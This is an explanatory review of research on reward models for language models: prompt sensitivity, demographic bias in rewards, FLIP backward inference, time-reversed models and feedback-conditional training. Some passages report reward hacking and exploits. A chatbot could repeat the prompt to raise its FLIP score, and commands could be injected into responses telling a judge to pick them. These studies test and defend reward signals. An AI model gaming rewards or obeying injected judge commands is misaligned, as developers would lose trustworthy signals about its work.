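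Dou and colleagues also edited some prompts by hand so that a good response no longer fitted. In their illustrative example, the response's reward rose from 2.87 to 2.95 after the edit. These scores belong to different prompts, so the rise doesn't establish that the model ignored the edit. If the edited prompt raises the scores of all responses, this response could score slightly higher than before but still rank below better answers. Scoring a second response that fits the edited prompt would settle the matter, because the two responses could then be compared under the same prompt.

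The team's correction, AttnRM, changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Another language model first marks the parts of the prompt that matter for judging the response. The reward model computes its score at the final token, so training increases that token's attention to the marked parts and penalises uneven attention within them. Training also keeps the usual loss on comparisons.

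Dou and colleagues trained chatbots with each kind of reward model and compared their responses. On requests for help, responses from the chatbot trained with AttnRM won 38% of comparisons, lost 22% and tied the rest. On summaries, they won 62% and lost 29%. These figures suggest that AttnRM gives a better training signal, but they don't measure whether the reward falls when a response no longer fits its prompt.

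Low attention to a prompt's words also doesn't prove that the model ignores them. In the standard reward model, about a third of the attention went to the marker at the end of the prompt, which may already hold information from the words before it.

### Scoring one response under many prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, and scored each one under its own prompt and four others chosen at random. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored the response highest under its own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average. This method requires a list of candidate prompts, unlike asking a language model to infer the prompt in words.

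The undetermined shifts can't explain this average drop. A prompt with a large shift raises the scores of its own responses, but it raises scores just as much when it is the wrong prompt for other responses, so the shifts largely cancel in the average. They could still have reversed many individual comparisons. Adding a large random number to all rewards under each prompt would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but the correct prompt would then win little more often than chance. The high success rates show that the actual shifts are mostly small compared with the penalty for a wrong prompt.

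Three of the six models were trained on pairwise comparisons and three on numerical ratings, but their developers used different data. To compare the two methods under the same conditions, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same 6,667 response pairs from HelpSteer2. Wrong prompts lowered scores by about 2.0 standard deviations after pairwise (Bradley-Terry) training and about 2.8 after training on ratings.

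The result for Bradley-Terry training is close to a direct test of this kind of reversal. The training never compared two prompts, yet the model learned to score a response lower when it did not belong to the prompt. This is probably partly because rejected responses sometimes fail to address the question. A model that has learned to penalise irrelevant responses can apply the same rule when the prompt changes instead of the response. Pretraining on ordinary text presumably also taught the model which replies tend to follow which questions.

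Random prompts make the test easy, since a recipe obviously does not answer a question about tax. In a harder version, a language model wrote three prompts on a related task. These prompts lowered the six models' scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations.

The researchers also replaced every response with a stock reply that thanked the user and promised to help. This reply suited the original prompt and the three related ones equally, so the original should have scored highest 25% of the time. With two models, it scored highest 43% and 47% of the time. Part of these models' apparent success therefore came from scoring the original prompts higher whatever the response, although they chose correctly at least 94% of the time with the real responses.

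The average score under a prompt also gives some information about how good the responses to that prompt are. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with four rated responses per prompt, this average correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same general instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so most of it depended on the models having the original prompts as input.

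### The same answer for different people

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. They analysed pairs for which the answer should be the same, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored each response under both versions of the prompt. The researchers included only responses that needed no change of wording, so the reward model scored the same text twice.

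| Measure | White compared with black | Male compared with female |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in reward | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| White or male version scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Difference for responses to the white or male version | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Difference for responses to the black or female version | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The last two rows show two separate effects. For race, prompts about white people have a constant advantage of 0.24, the average of 0.331 and 0.153. A response also receives a bonus of 0.09, half the difference between those two values, under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the constant advantage is 0.23 and the bonus is 0.15.

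The constant is the kind of shift that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. It has no effect on GRPO, but it would matter to a developer who used one cut-off score to filter responses to many users, because slightly more responses to white and male users would pass. The bonus does affect GRPO, since it changes which responses to the same prompt score highest. It rewards a chatbot for tailoring its answers to a user's race or gender even when the answers should be the same. When the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on these rewards, its answers became more helpful but more biased.

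Averaging each response's scores under both prompts doesn't fully solve this. A response that scores 10 and 2 averages 6 and beats one that scores 5 under both. Demir and colleagues found a better correction, which compares responses under a single prompt. A program swaps words such as "he" and "she" in the responses to the male prompt. The reward model then scores these edited responses under the female prompt, alongside the responses to the female prompt. Any shift in scores caused by the female prompt itself affects both sets equally and cancels out. Training penalises the remaining difference between the two sets' average rewards, then repeats the comparison under the male prompt.

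Three AI judges gave this correction the highest scores of the four the team tried for treating the two groups alike in open-ended answers. Bias still grew during training, but more slowly. The program leaves names unchanged, so it can miss differences that depend on them. The method corrects the chatbot's behaviour but does not remove the bias from the reward model.

### Putting different prompts on a common scale

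Numerical ratings can determine the level of the scores because they apply to single responses. Suppose people rate two responses 4 and 2, and the model gives them 3 and 1. The gap between the responses is right, but both scores are one point too low. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error into these two parts:

average squared error = error within the prompt + (mean reward − mean rating)².

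In the example, the error within the prompt is 0 and the other term is 1, so training that uses only the gap would correct nothing.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts in three ways. One version used the correct mean rating for each prompt, one used means shuffled between prompts, and one had no term for the mean. They then pooled the responses to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30% that each model scored highest. People had rated these responses from 0 to 4.

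| Training | Correct comparisons within a prompt | Mean rating of the responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Shuffled means | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| No term for the mean | 76.1% | 3.23 |

Random selection would give a mean rating of 2.85, and perfect selection 3.81. The model trained without the mean was the best at comparing responses to the same prompt, but it selected a worse set than the model trained with correct means. In the experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, the Bradley-Terry model's selections were rated 0.18 points lower on average than those of the model trained on ratings.

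Removing the differences between prompts altogether made selection worse. The researchers estimated the average score for each HelpSteer prompt from separate responses and subtracted it, which left the ranking of responses within each prompt unchanged. This lowered the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for the six released models. The practical value of better selection remains uncertain, because a preliminary test found no detectable difference between language models trained on data filtered with the original scores and those trained on data filtered with the adjusted scores.

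Developers could instead ask people to compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley-Terry formula does not require the prompts to be the same. The formula treats each prompt-response pair as a player in a tournament. In Chatbot Arena, where the players are chatbots, 130 of them took part in 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each response usually takes part in only one comparison, so the model has to predict its score from features that the response shares with others, including responses to different prompts.

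With responses to two prompts, the probability becomes

P(y₁ under x₁ preferred to y₂ under x₂) = σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)).

When a comparison pairs the same response with two different prompts, shifting the rewards for one prompt changes the predicted probability, so the shift can be detected from the data. Without shared weights, determining the relative reward levels of 1,000 prompts would take at least 999 such comparisons, because they must connect all the prompts.

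Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses across prompts is better in theory than comparing only responses to the same prompt. They ran more than 12,000 experiments on reward models with six language models and two datasets, varying the quantity, quality and pairing of the labels. They tested six levels of labelling noise, which suggests that the raters were simulated. Simulated raters can compare answers to unrelated questions as easily as answers to the same question, but people may find unrelated answers much harder to compare.

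Raters' personal tastes could also distort comparisons across prompts more than comparisons within one prompt. Sun and colleagues model a rater as comparing the value of each response plus a personal bias. A rater who loves astronomy, for example, may favour any answer about the sky. This bias cancels when both responses answer the same question, but not when one is about tax. Comparisons across prompts can therefore put a reward model's scores for different prompts on a common scale, while adding some of the raters' interests to those scores.

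Such comparisons still don't directly test which prompt a response suits, because the responses differ as well as the prompts. Developers could test this by showing raters one response and two prompts, and asking which prompt the response suits better. The same formula applies, with y₁ and y₂ replaced by a single response. Developers could also generate easy examples without raters by pairing each response with its real prompt and a random one. But reward models already do well on random prompts, so they would probably learn more from prompts that are hard to tell apart, such as the questions about blue skies and red sunsets.

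## Recovering the prompt from the response

Reward models usually score a response higher under its real prompt than under a random one, but this comparison requires a list of prompts. A language model can instead guess the prompt from the response, without such a list. If the guess resembles the real prompt, the response probably fits. Backward inference uses this resemblance as the reward, so it relies on the answer to a reverse question instead of a forward judgement.

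### How FLIP scores a response

The method in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, which has the name FLIP, takes two steps. First, a language model sees the response without its prompt and infers a single instruction that could have produced it. Then a program counts the words that the real and inferred instructions have in common and calculates

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the real instruction + words in the inferred one).

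The program ignores capital letters, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Suppose the real instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution", which has six words, not counting "the". If the model infers "Explain the causes of the French Revolution", four of its five words match, and the score is 8/11, or 0.73. A response about the wrong revolution might lead the model to infer "Explain the causes of the Russian Revolution", which still scores 6/11, or 0.55. A good guess in different words can score lower. "What led to the French Revolution?" shares only two words with the real instruction and scores 4/11, or 0.36.

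F1 is crude, but it worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried. When four Qwen3 models inferred the instructions, FLIP picked the best of four responses 37.4% of the time with F1. This fell to 31.8% when a 32-billion-parameter model rated the similarity of the two instructions instead. The researchers suggest that measures of meaning penalise differences in key details too little. Such a measure may treat "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as similar, even though swapping them changes the question.

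In theory, the reward should take account of every prompt x′ that the response y might have had, which gives an expected reward of

Σ_x′ s(x, x′) × P(x′ | y),

where x is the real prompt and s the similarity. FLIP uses only one inferred prompt. This is a reasonable shortcut if the response is long and specific enough to point clearly to one prompt, and FLIP's advantage over judges was in fact largest for long responses.

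### A large gain from a low starting point

The researchers tested FLIP on 1,313 items from RewardBench 2, using 13 general-purpose models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. Each item has one correct response among four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For comparison, they also used the same models as judges in three ways: rating each response from 1 to 10, comparing the responses in pairs, or picking the best from all four at once.

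| Subset | Rating | Pairs | All four at once | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 19.5% | 24.2% | 27.3% | 59.6% |
| Factuality | 16.4% | 20.0% | 19.5% | 27.9% |
| Precise instructions | 12.2% | 17.2% | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 17.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Average | 17.3% | 19.7% | 21.0% | 34.5% |

The paper's headline claim is that FLIP outperforms judges by 79.6%, the average of three relative gains: 99.4% over judges that rate responses, 75.1% over those that compare pairs and 64.3% over those that choose from all four. The percentages are large partly because the judges did worse than chance. FLIP beat random guessing by 9.5 points on average, and about nine-tenths of that came from the Focus subset. On the other three subsets, it scored within three points of chance.

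The judges fell below chance partly because the researchers counted ties and unreadable verdicts as errors. They argue that a training program can't use such outputs either. When they left out invalid outputs, FLIP averaged 40.2% and the best judging method 34.3%. FLIP still led by 20 points on Focus, but on the other subsets it ranged from half a point behind the best judging method to 2.2 points ahead. This comparison is rough because each method produced valid outputs for different items.

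FLIP suits the Focus subset because a response that drifts off topic appears to answer a different prompt. One prompt asked for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected response described American public opinion before and after the bombings, so the model inferred a request for an overview of public opinion. Even so, the correct response scored only slightly higher, at 0.341 compared with 0.318 for the rejected one.

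### Larger models and trained reward models

FLIP also helped six models with 12 to 32 billion parameters on the Focus subset. But these models were better judges than the small ones, and they did better on factuality and mathematics when they compared responses directly. The table also compares FLIP on a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a Skywork scalar reward model of the same size.

| Subset | Six medium models, best judging method | Same models, FLIP | Qwen3-0.6B, FLIP | Skywork 0.6B, trained reward model |
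|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 47.3% | 70.3% | 65.7% | 79.5% |
| Factuality | 32.9% | 27.9% | 28.4% | 58.0% |
| Precise instructions | 21.5% | 24.5% | 24.6% | 40.0% |
| Mathematics | 36.1% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 71.6% |

The difference is clearest for Gemma-3-27B, which picked the correct mathematical response 59.2% of the time when comparing pairs and 25.7% of the time with FLIP. The model could evidently tell many right answers from wrong ones, but this ability had little effect on the prompts it inferred.

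The researchers attribute FLIP's advantage in small models to a gap between generating and judging ability, which they expect to be wider when models are small. The results for medium models fit this explanation, since the advantage shrinks as judging improves. But the gap alone doesn't explain why FLIP does so well on one subset and so poorly on the rest.

Skywork, the trained reward model, did better than FLIP on every subset. Its scores come from a public leaderboard with slightly different scoring rules, but these could hardly explain its 45-point lead in mathematics. Skywork was trained on millions of preference pairs, whereas FLIP needs none, so the researchers recommend FLIP only to developers who have no suitable trained reward model. Combining FLIP with weak judges doesn't help. A majority vote between FLIP and the three judging methods was right only 20.4% of the time on the small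 models.

### Choosing and training with the inferred prompt

The researchers also used FLIP to choose the best of 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, accuracy rose from 54.0% for a single response to 62.5%. On competition mathematics, it rose from 23.7% to 27.1%. The benefit comes from inferring the prompt, since a simpler method that skips this step and only counts the words shared by the prompt and the response lowered the scores to 52.3% and 22.3%.

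In another experiment, the researchers used the FLIP reward to train a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model by GRPO on 12,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. They compared FLIP with ratings from the same small model, testing the trained models on five benchmarks covering reasoning, science, instruction following and mathematics.

| Source of the reward | Average of five benchmarks | IFEval |
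|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.3% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, rating | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FLIP | 64.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, rating | 64.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, FLIP | 64.9% | 78.6% |

FLIP added about one point more than ratings did. The researchers give no margins of error for these scores, so the small differences are uncertain. An improvement on a benchmark also doesn't prove that FLIP can assess the skill it tests. On Minerva Math, for example, the model improved from 89.1% to 91.8% with ratings and to 92.3% or 93.0% with FLIP, so ratings produced most of the gain that FLIP did.

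### False answers and refusals

A response can make its prompt easy to infer and still be wrong. The correct explanation and the false claim that the colour comes from the sea both obviously answer "Why is the sky blue?", so FLIP would probably score them about equally.

Some factual errors change the inferred prompt. If the prompt asks which animal symbolises the United States and the response is about pandas, a model may infer a question about China. When a prompt asked for 20 animated films from the 1990s and a response included several from the 2000s, the model inferred a request for films from 1991 to 2005. That response scored 0.186, compared with 0.381 for the correct list. These errors made the responses look like correct answers to other questions. A wrong explanation of why the sky is blue doesn't change the inferred prompt, and the weak result on the Factuality subset suggests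 that many errors are like this.

One of the paper's mathematical examples shows a similar limit. The task was to find how many billions of protons would release a given amount of energy. The rejected response found the number of protons but didn't convert it into billions. The instruction inferred from the correct response included the unit, so that response scored 0.419 and the rejected one 0.375. FLIP rewarded the correct response for using the requested format, but this doesn't show that it would detect an error in the calculation.

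The researchers reply that no measure of quality is perfect, and that they found no case in their data where different instructions led to the same response. But a reward has to separate several responses to the same instruction, which is a different problem. If all the candidates answer the right question, they may all lead to the same inferred prompt.

The researchers left two parts of RewardBench 2 out of the test. In the part about ties, responses are single words, which reveal little about the prompt. In the part about safety, the correct response is a refusal. "I can't help with that" could answer thousands of prompts, whereas the prompt for detailed weapon-making instructions is easy to infer, so FLIP would reward the harmful response. The researchers suggest reversing the reward for dangerous prompts, but they haven't tested this, and a developer would first have to identify those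 prompts.

### Repeating the prompt to raise the score

A chatbot could get a high reward by simply including the prompt in its response. The researchers tested a version of this by adding a paraphrase of the prompt to a randomly chosen wrong response. They also tried adding commands to choose that response or give it the highest score. FLIP lost some accuracy but remained more accurate than the judges at every model size. The commands were a weak test of FLIP because they are addressed to a judge, and the model in FLIP only infers an instruction.

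Training is a harder test, because it gives the chatbot many chances to discover the trick. The researchers measured repetition on IFBench, a benchmark of unusual instructions, before and after training with FLIP:

| Repetition in the response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, word for word | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Part of the prompt, word for word | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt | 34.3% | 35.3% |

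Copying became less common and paraphrasing hardly changed, so this training run didn't teach the chatbot to repeat the prompt. Repetition was common on this benchmark from the start, although the researchers elsewhere describe it as relatively rare. Longer training or a different chatbot might still increase repetition. The researchers acknowledge that copying the prompt could work as an attack and that they have not developed a defence.

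### Time-reversed language models

FLIP gives a correct guess a lower score if it is worded differently from the real prompt. A developer with access to a model's probabilities can avoid this by measuring how probable the real prompt is, given the response. Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) did this with several Google models in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*.

One version uses an ordinary language model. The researchers give it the answer, followed by words such as "is the answer to", and record the probability of the question. They train another version from scratch on text in reverse order, so that it predicts each token from those that come after it. Since answers usually follow questions in ordinary text, this training teaches the model to predict questions from answers. A third version learns to predict in both directions.

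When a developer compares several answers A to one question Q, P(Q) is the same for all of them. By Bayes' rule, ranking the answers by P(Q | A) therefore gives the same order as ranking them by P(A | Q) / P(A), which is how much more likely the answer is after this question than in general. A vague answer that would fit almost any question has a high P(A), which lowers its score.

Yerram and colleagues worked out what would happen if this score served as the reward in RLHF. The solution that Korbak and colleagues derived for RLHF multiplies the original probability of a response by exp(reward/β). If the reward is log P(Q | A) and α stands for 1/β, the new probability of an answer is

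P_new(A | Q) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(Q | A)^α.

If the reward is instead the language model's own log probability for the answer, the result is

P_new(A | Q) ∝ P(A | Q)^(1+α),

which only makes the model more confident in the answers it already preferred.

Suppose a model gives a vague answer 60% of the time and a specific one 40% of the time. The question has a probability of 0.01 given the vague answer and 0.04 given the specific one. With α = 1, the model's own score raises the share of the vague answer to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The reverse score raises the share of the specific answer to 0.016 / (0.006 + 0.016), or 73%.

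### Reverse scores for answers, documents and safety filters

Yerram and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of 16 answers from Google's Gemini-Pro-1.0 to each of 805 questions, but didn't train a chatbot on them. A version of GPT-4 then compared each chosen answer with one of its own. The researchers ran similar tests with two Mixtral models from the French company Mistral. For the smaller model, 8x7B, the comparison was with answers from the larger one, 8x22B, instead of GPT-4's. The table gives the percentage of wins, corrected for answer length.

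| How the answer was chosen | Gemini-Pro-1.0 | Mixtral 8x22B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse score, right-to-left model | 32.44 | 31.84 | 44.13 |
| Reverse score, prompted ordinary model | 29.19 | 31.95 | 42.07 |
| Forward score, model that wrote the answers | 27.05 | 30.74 | 43.56 |
| Forward score, separate model | 24.27 | 28.67 | 40.11 |

With Gemini, the right-to-left model beat the generator's own score by more than five points. With the two Mixtral models, its leads were only 1.1 and 0.6 points, less than the standard errors of the win rates. The prompted model did worse than the generator's own score with the smaller Mixtral. Without the correction for length, the right-to-left model's leads were larger, at 2.7 and 5.1 points for the two Mixtral models, which suggests that it tended to choose longer answers.

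Reverse scoring had a much bigger advantage in finding documents. On a collection of medical texts, the prompted model scored 48.1 out of 100 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while forward scoring, which uses the probability of each document given the query, reached 3.9. Forward scoring compares the probabilities of different documents, which vary greatly with their length and vocabulary, whereas reverse scoring compares the probability of the same short query after each document.

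The models can also write the missing question, as in FLIP, which is useful for safety. A filter may miss a disguised harmful request, but the answer often reveals what the request was about. The researchers had a reverse model generate several questions from each answer and ran the same filter on those questions. They blocked the answer if the filter rejected more than a set number of them. With a threshold of four, the right-to-left model caught 8 of 11 harmful questions that the filter had missed in one dataset, and 25 of 72 disguised requests in another. It blocked none of the harmless questions designed to look suspicious, and about 2% of ordinary ones.

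### An answer to a neighbouring question

Yerram and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, reverse scoring can eliminate answers to the wrong question. Their forward model confuses questions that differ by a single token, so it might give the capital of Austria when asked for the capital of Australia. The reverse model can similarly confuse answers that differ by one token. The theorem assumes that answers to different questions always differ by at least two tokens, so the reverse model assigns zero probability to the real question when given an answer to the similar one. Training on the reverse score then eliminates all such answers.

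If we treat each word as one token, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Vienna is the capital of Austria" differ in two places, so the proof covers them. The shorter answers "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Vienna" differ in only one place, so the reverse model could confuse them. The researchers acknowledge that real questions and answers are less tidy.

In the theorem's setting, every wrong response is a correct answer to some other question. The theorem therefore covers off-topic responses, which are the errors FLIP detects best. It doesn't cover a false explanation of why the sky is blue, because that explanation doesn't correctly answer any neighbouring question.

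### LEDOM and Reverse Reward

The Google models are not public. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues trained open right-to-left models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens, along with forward models of the same design on the same data. Reverse training made the models weaker at most ordinary tasks. The 7-billion-parameter reverse model solved 1.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 16.8% for the forward model of the same size. On trivia questions it scored 39.1%, compared with 57.3%. Given "is the author of Harry Potter", it could supply the name that comes before, but it was trained to predict in that direction, so it has not overcome the reversal curse in general.

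Yin and colleagues use LEDOM to check the work of forward models. Their Reverse Reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = P_forward(y | x)^(1−λ) × P_reverse(x | y)^λ.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the reverse model. If both models described the same text perfectly, Bayes' rule would give

log R(x, y) = log P(y | x) − λ log P(y) + λ log P(x).

The last term is the same for all responses to one prompt, so the reverse model in effect adds a penalty for responses that are common in general. Engineers call this a noisy-channel score, and machine translation has long used similar scores.

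Yin and colleagues argue that the reverse direction also gives a sharper signal. The uncertainties in the two directions, measured as entropies H, obey the identity

H(Y | X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(X).

Responses tend to be longer and more varied than prompts, so H(Y) is usually larger than H(X), and it is easier to predict the prompt from the response than the response from the prompt. But a predictable prompt doesn't necessarily help to separate right responses from wrong ones. For example, both explanations of the blue sky make the question easy to guess.

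The paper also offers a proof that Reverse Reward penalises hallucinated reasoning. It compares a correct response with a hallucinated one that has about the same forward probability, and assumes that the prompt is less probable given the hallucinated one. That the correct response gets the higher reward follows almost immediately from this assumption. The assumption is demanding because, by the formula above, when two responses are equally probable after the prompt, the one that is rarer elsewhere gets the higher reward. Reverse Reward would therefore rank a rare truth above a common misconception, but it would also rank an unusual falsehood above a familiar fact.

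### Results in mathematics

To test Reverse Reward, the team fine-tuned LEDOM on 100,000 mathematics examples in reverse order. Three forward models specialised in mathematics then wrote several solutions to each problem, and Reverse Reward picked one. The team mainly compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the forward model always takes the most probable next token.

| Forward model | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, Reverse Reward | AIME 2024, greedy | AIME 2024, Reverse Reward | AMC 2023, greedy | AMC 2023, Reverse Reward |
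|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 42.0% | 43.6% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| QwenMath | 78.0% | 80.8% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| OpenMath2 | 64.0% | 65.0% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Reverse Reward matched or improved on greedy decoding in every case and beat a random choice from the same solutions. On GSM8K, it gained between 0.5 and 2.3 points over greedy decoding. The largest percentage gains come from small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an increase from 10.0% to 16.7% means two more correct answers.

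These comparisons don't show how much the reverse model contributed. Reverse Reward includes the forward probability, but the researchers didn't report results for choosing by that probability alone. They also didn't compare Reverse Reward with a trained reward model or a majority vote among the solutions. The number of solutions is also unclear, since the paper gives it as 64 in the main text and 4 in an appendix.

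One example shows how the reverse model might help. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When she is 40% of the way through, her computer restarts for 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The correct answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. In the solution with the highest forward probability, she resumes where she stopped. A reader could not tell from that solution that the problem required her to start again, and Reverse Reward gave a higher score to a solution that included this condition. The forward model's mistake was to omit part of the prompt. If its solution had followed every condition but divided 200 by 2 incorrectly, the problem would have been as easy to recover as from a correct solution.

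Reverse Reward can also score a solution after each step and drop the least promising attempts. For OpenMath2, this raised the score on AMC 2023 from 40.0% to 42.5% but lowered it on AIME 2024 to 6.7%, below greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues suspect that on long problems it discarded some attempts that would have succeeded.

### What training as a judge would add

None of these models was first trained to predict judgements, as a reward model is. FLIP uses general-purpose language models, while Google's right-to-left models and LEDOM were trained directly in the reverse direction, predicting earlier text from later text. These results show that recovering the prompt helps in choosing responses, but they are not evidence that a reward model learns to recover the prompt from forward training.

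Google's prompted model comes somewhat closer, since it was trained only from left to right and could still score a question after its answer. But both texts were in its context, and its training text must have included many passages in which a question follows the information that answers it. Its success is therefore no more surprising than a model reversing a fact given in its prompt.

A direct test would train one of two copies of a language model to judge responses in words, then have both copies infer prompts from responses neither had seen. If the trained copy recovered the prompts more accurately, its forward training would have carried over. A third copy, trained on the same texts with the verdicts shuffled, would show whether any improvement came from the judgements or from reading more prompts and responses. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* notes that FLIP can run on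 a generative model that has already had reward training, so the method for this test exists, but the paper's experiments don't include the comparison.

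## Generating a response from the feedback it should receive

FLIP and the right-to-left models work back from a response to its prompt. Full inversion works back from the judgement to the response, and the most direct way to get a model that can do this is to train it on that question. The data can be the same as for a judge that writes comments, namely prompts, responses and the feedback on them. A judge learns to predict the feedback. A feedback-conditional policy reads the prompt and the feedback, and learns to produce the response. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model that chooses what to do.)

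### From reward targets to written comments

The idea has precedents in reinforcement learning. A robot that aims for one target and hits another has still shown how to hit the second, so developers can relabel the attempt and train the robot on it. In 2019, Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine applied a similar idea to rewards by training a policy to predict an action from the situation and the reward that followed. To get actions that would earn a high reward, they then gave the policy a high reward as input.

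In language models, researchers first used simple labels. In 2023, Korbak and others pretrained models on text with a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage, then generated new text after the "good" marker. Chain of Hindsight, from the same year, replaced the markers with words that introduced one answer as better and another as worse. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in methods that learn from corrected responses. Early versions trained only on the correction, without the critique behind it, whereas ALT (2024) kept the critique in the prompt.

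In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on free-form written comments. They argue that a single score loses too much information. For example, a response that is redundant but correct and one that is compact but full of typos might both receive a score of 0.8.

### What the training aims for

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and p(c | x, y) the probability that this response draws comment c. Bayes' rule then gives the target, where P(c | x) is the overall probability of the comment:

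P(y | x, c) = π₀(y | x) × p(c | x, y) / P(c | x).

This is also the RLHF solution that Korbak and colleagues derived, with log p(c | x, y) as the reward and a penalty strength β of 1.

To use that reward directly, a developer would need to know the probability of a particular comment, but a human rater supplies only the comment itself. Maximum likelihood training avoids this problem. The developer samples responses from the original model, collects a comment on each, and trains a model π_θ to lower the average of −log π_θ(y | x, c). This average equals

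constant + average over prompts and comments of KL(P(y | x, c) ‖ π_θ(y | x, c)).

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when π_θ matches the target for every comment in the data. Training does not require anyone to tell the model which comments are good, because the user later chooses a positive one and puts it in the prompt.

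In the earlier example with two response types, a perfectly trained policy asked for a "good" response would produce type 1 83% of the time. This correctly answers the reverse question but is a poor way to please raters, who approve type 2 far more often.

### The online stage

Luo's team added a second stage that moves the model towards responses with higher approval. The model generates responses to match a positive comment, and the rater comments on them. The model then trains on each response paired with the rater's comment instead of the original one. If the original comment was "correct and clear" but the rater found a mistake, the model trains on the response as an example of a flawed one.

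In the ideal case with a single positive comment, each round multiplies the probability of a response by p(c | x, y) once more. Raters approve 90% of type 2 and 50% of type 1, so each round multiplies the odds of type 2 by 1.8. The share of type 1 falls from 83% to 74%, 61% and 46% over the first three rounds, and to about 1% after ten. After t rounds, the result is the RLHF solution with β = 1/(t + 1), so the original model has steadily less influence.

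### How it compared with training on scores

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, in place of human raters. For each response, GPT-5-nano wrote a casual comment like a user's and a more precise one like a professional reviewer's, and gave the response a score. The mathematics data came from a collection of 251,000 problems.

The team compared the method with GRPO, which used GPT-5-nano's scores, and with fine-tuning on correct solutions only. The general reasoning results come from separate training on questions from many subjects.

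| Training | Mathematics, average of five tests | General reasoning, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct solutions, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

With both stages, the feedback-conditional policy did about as well as the best score-based method. Its lead of 0.3 points is too small to show that it is better. Using 512 prompts per round instead of 2,048 lowered its mathematics average to 35.3%, a much larger difference than that lead. Casual comments lowered the average to 32.8%, which is still well above the untrained model.

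Luo and colleagues say the method doesn't need verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering. In this experiment, the model learned from the comments, but the researchers used checked answers and scores to prepare the data. They kept only problems for which the model's eight attempts included both correct and incorrect solutions, and collected feedback on one of each. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments were positive.

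Later in training, GPT-5-nano scored the GRPO model's responses higher, although the two models were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that their method avoids reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its work. That is plausible because GRPO trains on the score directly. But the GRPO model's solutions might also have been clearer and so deserved higher scores.

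In the online stage, when the requested comments included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter responses, received more such praise, and then trained on those responses. Response length kept falling and training became unstable. After the team removed comments about length, responses gradually became longer.

### Requests for good, bad and unusual feedback

To check whether the model had learned what the comments meant, the team requested four different ones on MATH-500:

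| Requested comment | Correct answers | Responses containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, but with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |

An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model also received these requests in its prompt. It scored between 76.2% and 77.5% each time and never wrote code, so the feedback-conditional model's sensitivity to the comments must have come largely from its special training.

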